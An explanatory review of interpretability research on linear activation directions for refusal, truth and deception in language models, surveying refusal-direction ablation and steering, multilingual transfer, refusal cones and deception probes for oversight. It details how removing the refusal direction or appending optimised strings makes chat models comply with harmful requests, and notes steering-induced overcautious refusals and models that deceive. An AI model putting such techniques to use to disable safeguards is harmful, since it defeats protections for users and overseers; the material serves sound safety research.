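# Shared Low-Dimensional Directions for Refusal, Truthfulness and Deception in Language Models

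## What a direction in a language model is, and what it would mean for one to be shared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and do arithmetic on. They can often tell a true statement from a false one, or an honest answer from one the model gave when instructed to lie, by measuring how far an activation extends along one fixed line, or direction. Pushing activations along such a line can also change what the model does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) turned refusal off and on in 13 chat models, using one direction per model.

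Safety researchers care about these directions because a model's output can mislead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that safety training and adversarial testing, which work on behaviour alone, are not robust to failures such as a model that behaves well in order to deceive. A direction that tracked deception would give an overseer something to check besides the model's output. Researchers disagree about how general these directions are, partly because they use "shared" for several different claims.

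### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it.

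A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) works on each token separately. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, the update is

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

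After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention draws only on the current token and those before it. Among a sentence's tokens, only the last has activations that can reflect the whole sentence, so researchers usually read activations there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, take activations at the full stop that ends each statement. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Counting one vector per token per layer, a twenty-token prompt produces about 2.6 million numbers.

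Developers train a language model in two stages. They first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests, which produces a chat model. A chat model receives each request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that separate the user's words from the reply. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the template tokens that follow the request, where the model has the entire request available but has not begun its answer.

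### Finding a direction

A direction is a fixed vector $r$ in the residual stream. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$, and the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ (multiply matching entries, then add up) measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If a layer's activation extends far along this direction, the model is treating the input as strongly furry at that layer.

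Such a direction need not line up with any one of the 4,096 coordinates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers have to find the interesting directions from examples.

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations for two classes of input, $D_+$ and $D_-$, average each class, and subtract:

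$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} x.$$

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers per token instead of thousands, and the average activation was (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is (2, 0), which scales to the unit vector (1, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) extends 2.5 along this direction. The halfway point between the two averages is 2, so the new activation falls on the harmful side.

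The other common tool is a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activation into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ shifts the threshold. Logistic regression, the usual way to choose them, adjusts both until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. Since $w$ is a vector in the same space as the activation, every linear probe defines a direction. One can also skip the fitting and use the difference in means as $w$, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did with true and false statements.

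### Scoring a probe and comparing two directions

The standard score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If a probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the classes separate cleanly along the direction but the probe has them backwards, which happens with some truth probes on sentences containing "not". AUROC depends only on ranking, so a probe can score 1.0 on new data and still misclassify half of it if all the scores fall on one side of the original threshold.

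To compare two directions without any test data, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within a couple of hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, even though two arrows drawn on paper at that angle would look unrelated. A cosine near zero is unremarkable, because nearly any two vectors would have one.

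Comparing directions by cosine also assumes that ordinary angles in the activation space carry meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that one can stretch and shear the space of a model's final activations and make a compensating change to its output vectors, which changes the cosines between directions but leaves every prediction the same. Training therefore gives no particular reason to think that these angles are meaningful, and a cosine is best read alongside a test of how each direction performs.

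### Changing activations

Two operations change the model's activations while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) to the average harmless activation (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the average harmful one. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x.$$

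Ablation subtracts 2.5 times (1, 0) from (2.5, 4), which leaves (0, 4). It sets the first number to 0 for every request, so that number no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one, because the first number averages 1 for harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the removed component back in. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that steering depends on the vector's length, while ablation depends only on its orientation.

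### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

A probe that scores well on new examples shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear readout can recover the property, from its use, meaning that later computation depends on it. They find that the literature often conflates the two. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews experiments with mixed results. Some researchers altered activations with the help of a probe and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Others removed grammatical properties from the activations and concluded that probes do not always find such features.

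The number of dimensions makes this worse, because with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples, some weighted sum will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. And if all the harmful requests in the training set are also about chemistry, a probe may have learned to detect chemistry rather than harmfulness. For reasons like these, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

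An intervention directly tests whether the model uses a direction, by changing the activation along it and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. But a large enough change may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses without intervention. Removing the activation's component along the direction gives better evidence of normal use, because if refusals then stop, the model was relying on something that lay along that direction.

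The best direction for reading a concept may also be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose, in the two-number model, that the length of a request moves activations along (1, 1). The first number now mixes harmfulness with length, and the weights (1, −1) read harmfulness cleanly because subtracting the second number cancels the length. Logistic regression will settle near those weights if length varies widely in the training data, while the difference in means remains (2, 0) as long as both classes have the same average length. Marks and Tegmark count this sensitivity to other features as a defect of logistic regression when the aim is to find the direction along which a concept varies. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart and give different results for the activation (2.5, 4). It falls on the harmful side by the difference in means, but scores −1.5 under the weights (1, −1), where harmful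 requests average 2 and harmless ones 0. Steering with (1, −1) would change the apparent length of the request along with its harmfulness. Yao and colleagues make the general point that a probe's weights measure activations and a steering vector displaces them, and that treating the two as one object requires an extra assumption about distances and angles.

### Why anyone expects directions at all

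The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular concept, such as truth. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives three reasons to expect it. First, most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums, and a unit that matches its input against a template naturally produces more output the better the match. Second, a later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step, which it could not do if the feature were stored in a more tangled format. Third, a model that stores features as separate directions may generalise better from what it has seen. The paper also explains how a space with a few thousand dimensions could hold far more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number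 of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The paper calls packing features in this way superposition. It causes interference, which means that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Ablating the direction for one concept can therefore also remove part of the features stored in overlapping directions.

The idea that language models store features as directions remains a hypothesis. Its strongest version, that every feature is a single direction, is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weaker version, that some features have directions, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features. They propose that a testable claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Extending a result for Llama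 at layer 15 on sentences about cities to other models, layers or data would then require evidence from those settings.

### Three meanings of "shared"

The weakest claim is that a direction is shared across inputs of one kind. Removing a refusal direction reduces refusal, and adding it causes refusal. The direction would be shared in this sense if both effects occurred for requests about explosives and also for requests about fraud. A truth direction separates true statements from false ones, and would be shared if it also did so for statements about cities absent from the training data. Held-out examples of the same kind are enough to test this claim.

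A direction may also be shared across different kinds of refusals, true statements or lies. A model may refuse a request because the request is harmful or because the model lacks the information or ability to answer. True statements can be about geography or arithmetic. A model may lie because the prompt told it to or because a lie helps it reach a goal. Researchers test for this kind of sharing by measuring transfer, which means training a probe in one setting and scoring it in another. A probe that works on one kind of lie may not work on another. This matters most for a deception probe, a linear probe that separates a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones, because the lies it has to detect in use are unlikely to resemble the ones researchers could collect for training.

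The most ambitious claim is that refusal, truth and deception all share one direction. This direction could be a general signal for "something is wrong here" that rises for a harmful request, a false sentence and a planned lie. But each concept could equally have its own general direction, with no overlap between them.

The extent of this sharing determines how much an overseer can learn by inspecting a model. If safety-relevant processing runs through common representations that the model reuses, a handful of probes might cover much of it. But a search for common directions may miss special-purpose mechanisms that rarely operate. For example, when a direction is computed as a difference in means, a mechanism active in one harmful request out of a thousand moves the class average by only a thousandth of its own effect. A training set of 128 harmful requests, the size Arditi and colleagues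 used, would most likely contain no instance of it.

Some evidence links linearity to frequency in the training data. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, took a linear form, while relations between words that seldom do, such as company and chief executive, did not. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both relations well. These are factual associations, and the link with frequency is so far only a correlation, so the result does not carry over directly to refusal or lying. Still, it makes it risky to assume that everything a model has learned has a direction that a probe can find.

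## Removing and adding a refusal direction

Refusal is well suited to intervention experiments because it usually shows in the first few words of a reply. Later studies build on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models, whose weights anyone can download. The models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and have between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

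### The experiment on 13 chat models

For each model, the team recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing scam, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. The difference between the two sets' mean activations gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it has 160 candidates. The team tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's responses to harmless requests.

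The team then tested the direction on new instructions. They removed it while the models answered 100 harmful requests from ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation, and added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests. Without either change, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, removal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to explain the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and declined to list some present continuous verbs on the grounds that doing so would be illegal and unethical.

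The harmful requests cover ten categories, so the direction is shared at least across different types of harmful request. But nearly every request that the models refused without intervention was harmful, so the experiment does not test whether the direction is shared across different kinds of refusal. The sample is also small, so one refusal in 100 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 5%.

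A model so damaged that it produces nonsense would also stop refusing, so Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on the models after removing the direction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no model lost more than 2 percentage points. The largest drop on any test was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, which is relevant to whether refusal and truth overlap.

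The team also tried subtracting the vector instead of ablating the direction. Subtraction stopped refusals about equally well but did more harm to the model's other behavior. In Llama 3 8B, the average error in predicting the model's own ordinary replies (cross-entropy loss) rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction, but only to 0.213 with ablation. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount. Activations from harmless requests have only a small component along the direction, so the shift pushes them outside their normal range. Ablation is therefore a better way to measure what refusal depends on.

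### Differences between model families

The scores the team used to choose each vector let us compare all five families. Each score is the log-odds that a reply opens with a typical refusal word, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it does to the probability that it does not. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of such an opening, and −4.6 means about a 1% chance.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
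|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | −5.4 to −4.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | −6.7 and −11.1 | 2.0 and 1.9 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | −14.4 and −12.2 | 6.7 and 6.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | −5.3 to −4.4 | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | −9.7 and −7.8 | 7.7 and 0.1 |

Removing the refusal direction made refusal unlikely in every model. The effect of adding it varied more. Refusal became almost certain in both Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, but only slightly more likely than not in Llama 3 70B. These figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness a little, because the team chose each vector for its performance on these same instructions.

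Arditi and colleagues also gave the models a separate set of 159 harmful requests with the direction removed, and counted how often they produced a harmful reply. The result was much weaker for Llama 2 when it was given its developers' system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and here tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

| Model | Harmful replies without system prompt (%) | Harmful replies with system prompt (%) |
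|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 78.0 |

To test whether stronger wording in Llama 2's system prompt explained the difference, the team gave that prompt to Qwen, whose own prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The rate of harmful replies barely changed, at 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B. The team then tried 12 different system prompts on both families. Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% harmful replies with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. The team had computed its directions from requests with no system prompt, and in Llama 2 a system prompt apparently adds some way of avoiding harmful replies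 that remains after the direction is removed.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that their direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that a model largely stops refusing harmful requests when they remove the direction and refuses harmless requests when they add it. These claims describe the results of particular interventions and are weaker than logical necessity and sufficiency. If the direction were strictly necessary, no model could refuse a harmful request without it. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B with its system prompt still gave no harmful reply to about 96% of requests, although some of those replies may have been evasive or useless rather than refusals. Similarly, adding the direction produces a refusal only if later layers turn the added vector into one, and they do so in a model that safety training has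 prepared for it.

The selection step considered only vectors that could cause refusal when added, and from those took the one whose removal best suppressed refusal. That a single vector does both is therefore partly a product of the search. The result is still not a fluke, because the final tests used new requests, and the search found such a vector in each of 13 models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* describes itself as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract the direction. The chosen vector also came from very different depths, about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama 2 70B and over three quarters in Qwen 72B.

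A small control experiment suggests that the choice of candidate matters, because removing some average differences between harmful and harmless requests does not stop refusal. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed three difference-in-means vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. Removing the selected vector lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 2%. With a second candidate removed, the rate was 100%. Removing a third lowered it to 55% but also reduced the score on a science exam from 52.4% to 32.8%. The experiment included only two rejected candidates, so it does not show how many others would have worked.

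The scoring method used by Arditi and colleagues can also misclassify replies. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". With the refusal direction removed, Llama 3 70B answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round. That does not count as a refusal, even though the model did not do what the user asked. Qwen 72B opened one reply with a stock phrase and then gave the harmful outline anyway, which counts as a refusal.

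For this reason the team added the second score, from a classifier that judges whether a reply is harmful. With the direction removed from Llama 3 8B, 1% of its replies contained a stock phrase but the classifier judged 15% safe, so at least 14% were neither refusals by the first measure nor harmful by the second. The evidence that the direction is necessary is therefore strongest for explicit refusal and weaker for every other way of not helping. Removing the direction does more than block the stock phrases, since Llama 3 8B still wrote out "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when the team asked it to repeat that sentence.

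### One direction, many languages

All of these requests were in English, so a direction computed from them might depend on English wording and have no effect on the same request in Thai. Wang and colleagues translated the instructions into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families on 572 harmful requests per language. After each reply was translated back into English, a classifier labeled it as a refusal or as compliance.

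Before any intervention, the models' refusal rates varied by language. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three of the models complied with at this baseline.

| Model | English (%) | German (%) | Thai (%) | Korean (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

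Wang and colleagues treat every language except Yoruba as safety-aligned, meaning that the models refuse harmful requests in it fairly reliably. Removing the English direction substantially raised compliance in all of these languages and in every model. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance, to nearly 90% or more across the safety-aligned languages in the three models in the table. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

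The English refusal direction had a weaker effect in Yoruba. Removing it raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only to 28%. A direction computed from Yoruba requests transferred poorly to most other languages.

The team looked for an explanation in the geometry of the activations. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one can replace another. However, harmful and harmless requests lay closer together outside English. The team measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and falls to about 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. This suggests that the languages share a direction, but that it separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly in German, for example, than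 in English. Yoruba does not fit this explanation well. Its score in the same model was 0.32, higher than German's, but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a later study of 18 languages, measured the gap between the average harmful request and the average harmless one along a refusal direction. The study started from the average difference between English requests that a model refused and those it answered, then adjusted that direction before measuring the gap.

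| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The gap was close to zero for Swahili and for the five languages with the least training data: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. The positive averages are weaker evidence that languages share the direction than they look, because the adjustment explicitly rewarded directions that separated requests in other languages. The near-zero gaps are more informative because they remained despite that reward. The study did not remove or add this direction, so it shows only where requests lie along it.

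Ifebi and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Swahili, Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85, even under conditions in which the models often complied. The activations in those languages contained information about harmfulness, but too little of it lay along the refusal direction for the models to refuse reliably. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell towards chance in the late layers, so the information itself may be missing in those languages.

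In the first multilingual experiment, only Yoruba clearly had little training data, so it was unclear whether Yoruba was a special case. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added | Own direction removed |
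|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | not reported | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 | 95.5 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 | 72.2 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 | 92.0 |

Belarusian behaved much like English. In Bashkir and Tajik the model complied with most harmful requests to begin with, so removal had little room to raise the rate. Ivanova corrects for this by asking what fraction of the remaining refusals an intervention eliminated:

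$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}},$$

where $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ are the compliance rates before and after. By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The few refusals that did occur in these languages thus depended largely on the direction that matters in English. Adding the direction worked less well and only about halved compliance.

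Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often, and removing the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik requests. However, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik, though it is fair for Bashkir.

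These failures may have causes other than a missing refusal mechanism. The method needs harmful requests that the model refuses, and this model refuses few in either language. The best layer may also differ between the languages. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.01), but the two aligned better at layers 35 to 40. The translations may also be unreliable, because Ivanova checked the machine-translated Bashkir using knowledge of Russian and Turkish rather than of Bashkir itself. If the model gives an irrelevant answer to a garbled translation, the classifier still counts it as compliance.

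The English direction affects refusal in all 17 languages of the two intervention studies, but not every language yields a direction that works in other languages. One would expect this if a model had a single refusal mechanism that requests in some languages rarely activate. Such a mechanism does not explain why adding the direction works only partly in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The later steps that turn the direction into a refusal may be weaker in these languages, or the direction may need to be added more strongly than in English.

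### A point of control

The interventions show that these models have a direction along which a researcher can change whether they refuse, across many kinds of harmful request and many languages, with limited side effects. Removing the direction changes refusal, as adding it does, so the unaltered models must normally rely on something along it. All the models tested are open models from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary systems.

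It is less clear what the direction represents. In the training data, harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse, so a difference in means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger. They found some support for this in base models, which do not refuse. In the four pairs they examined, activations on harmful instructions aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as strongly in the base model as in the chat model. The direction therefore seems to exist before safety training, which then ties refusal to it. This would mean that the model reuses a concept it already had, but the evidence from base models comes from measuring similarity, not from an intervention.

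Wang and colleagues came closer to separating refusal from harmfulness by comparing harmful requests that a model had answered with harmful requests that it had refused. In six languages, shifting the model's activations for the answered requests towards those for the refused ones cut compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%. The opposite shift raised compliance on the refused requests from 0% to between 20% and 100%, depending on the model and language. So refusal can change while the request stays harmful. But the activations for the answered requests lay between those for the harmful and harmless groups, so the model may already have represented the answered requests as less harmful.

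Adding text to a prompt can also suppress the refusal direction, without anyone directly editing the activations. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests and appended a string of apparent nonsense that makes Qwen 1.8B comply. The activations' projection onto the refusal direction fell to about the level seen for harmless requests, but stayed high when the appended string was a random one of the same length. This is consistent with the intervention results, though the experiment tested only one such string on one model.

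These experiments do not show that only one direction controls refusal. Suppose that a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activations add up to more than 3.5, and that the numbers average (3, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Setting the first number to 0 for a harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 2 to the first number for a harmless request gives a total of 4, so the model refuses. By these tests, the first number is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. But the second number passes the same tests, and so does the diagonal between them, which determines the outcome. To find out whether a real model is like this, researchers have to search for other directions that control refusal.

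## Experiments that find several refusal directions

Averaging activations gives one direction for each layer and token, so it cannot show whether other directions would control refusal just as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effect on the model's behaviour, and found many that control refusal. This leaves open whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms or are different ways of influencing the same one.

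### Searching by effect

The search starts from a random vector and changes it in small steps. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests but leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues used similar tests to choose among averages they had already computed. This search uses the tests to adjust the vector itself, so the result can point in a direction that no average would.

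The team ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared each direction it found with the difference in means from the same layer, using a classifier to score replies to harmful requests. Averaged over the seven models, removing either kind of direction succeeded about 72% of the time. Subtracting the vector instead of ablating it succeeded 70% of the time with the searched directions and 66% with the differences in means. The searched directions also lowered scores less on most benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference in means lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points, while removing the searched direction did not lower it.

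The search still depends on the older method, because the team produced its target replies by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. It is therefore a search for other ways of causing the same replies. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms they find can be.

### Cones of refusal directions

The team then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They took several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered every mixture of them with no negative weights:

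$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

This region is called a cone, and $N$ is its dimension. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one is shaped like the corner of a room. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel them out.

The search adjusted all the vectors $b_i$ together, testing both the vectors and random mixtures of them. The team then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and measured the effect of removing each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as its dimension rose, so at the higher dimensions the search fell short of its aim that every direction control refusal.

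Wollschläger and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models supported larger cones. Performance fell faster in the smaller models with each added dimension. They suggest that larger models have room for larger cones because they represent each token with more numbers (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model). In Gemma 2 2B, many directions stopped working well once the cone reached five dimensions. Adding directions worked more reliably than removing them. In Qwen2.5, nearly all the directions still caused refusal when added, even in the larger cones.

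A cone does not by itself show that a model has more than one refusal mechanism. Recall the two-number model that refuses when its numbers add up to more than 3.5, with averages of (3, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Take any unit vector in the quarter-plane between the two axes, at an angle $\theta$ from the first. Removing it from (3, 3) leaves numbers that add up to

$$3 - 3\sin 2\theta,$$

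which is never more than 3, so the model answers. Adding twice the vector to (1, 1) gives a total of at least 4, so the model refuses. The whole quarter-plane is a two-dimensional refusal cone, yet the model makes its decision from a single sum.

The same arithmetic may explain why cones have a limited number of dimensions. If five numbers contributed equally to the sum, removing one would reduce the total by only a fifth, which might not be enough to stop a refusal. Adding a vector avoids this problem because it supplies a fixed amount, however little was there before.

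One experiment suggests that the directions differ in what they do. For each harmful request, the team tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful. With a few attempts per request, this worked better than sampling the same number of replies with a single direction removed. Some directions therefore seem to work on requests where others fail. With more attempts, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

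### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Two directions that are perpendicular might seem unable to affect each other. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top (x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

Removing one direction is guaranteed to leave a perpendicular direction unchanged only at the point where the researcher makes the change. Suppose that an activation starts as (3, 0) and the next layer copies the first number into the second, giving (3, 3). If the researcher sets the first number to 0 before that layer, the result is (0, 0). The second number has fallen from 3 to 0, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

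Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction made later activations align less strongly with the other. Some directions that seem separate may therefore be earlier and later parts of one process.

To exclude such cases, the team introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing one never changes how strongly the other shows up in the activations, at any layer $l$ under study:

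$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}$ is the model's activation with $\mu$ removed at every layer. The search penalised violations rather than forbidding them, so the independence is approximate.

The search found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Removing any of them worked better than removing a random vector, but directions found later had lower success rates. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better with each direction added, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions do not merely repeat the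 same information at different depths.

The team also tested whether input text alone could affect one of these directions. They trained strings of extra tokens both to suppress the direction and to make the model comply. The strings succeeded on 36% of harmful prompts, about the same rate as removing the direction. This shows that the direction responds to input, but not that suppressing it caused the compliance, because the strings were also trained to produce compliance and could have done so in another way.

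If two refusal directions are independent, neither is a copy of the other, but they could still belong to either one mechanism or two. In the model that refuses based on the sum of two numbers, neither number depends on the other, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one. If both numbers always rise for the same requests, they are part of one mechanism. If one rises for illegal requests and the other for requests the model cannot carry out, they belong to two mechanisms whose outputs are added together. Wollschläger and colleagues did not include requests that models refuse for reasons other than harm, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

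### Refusals for other reasons

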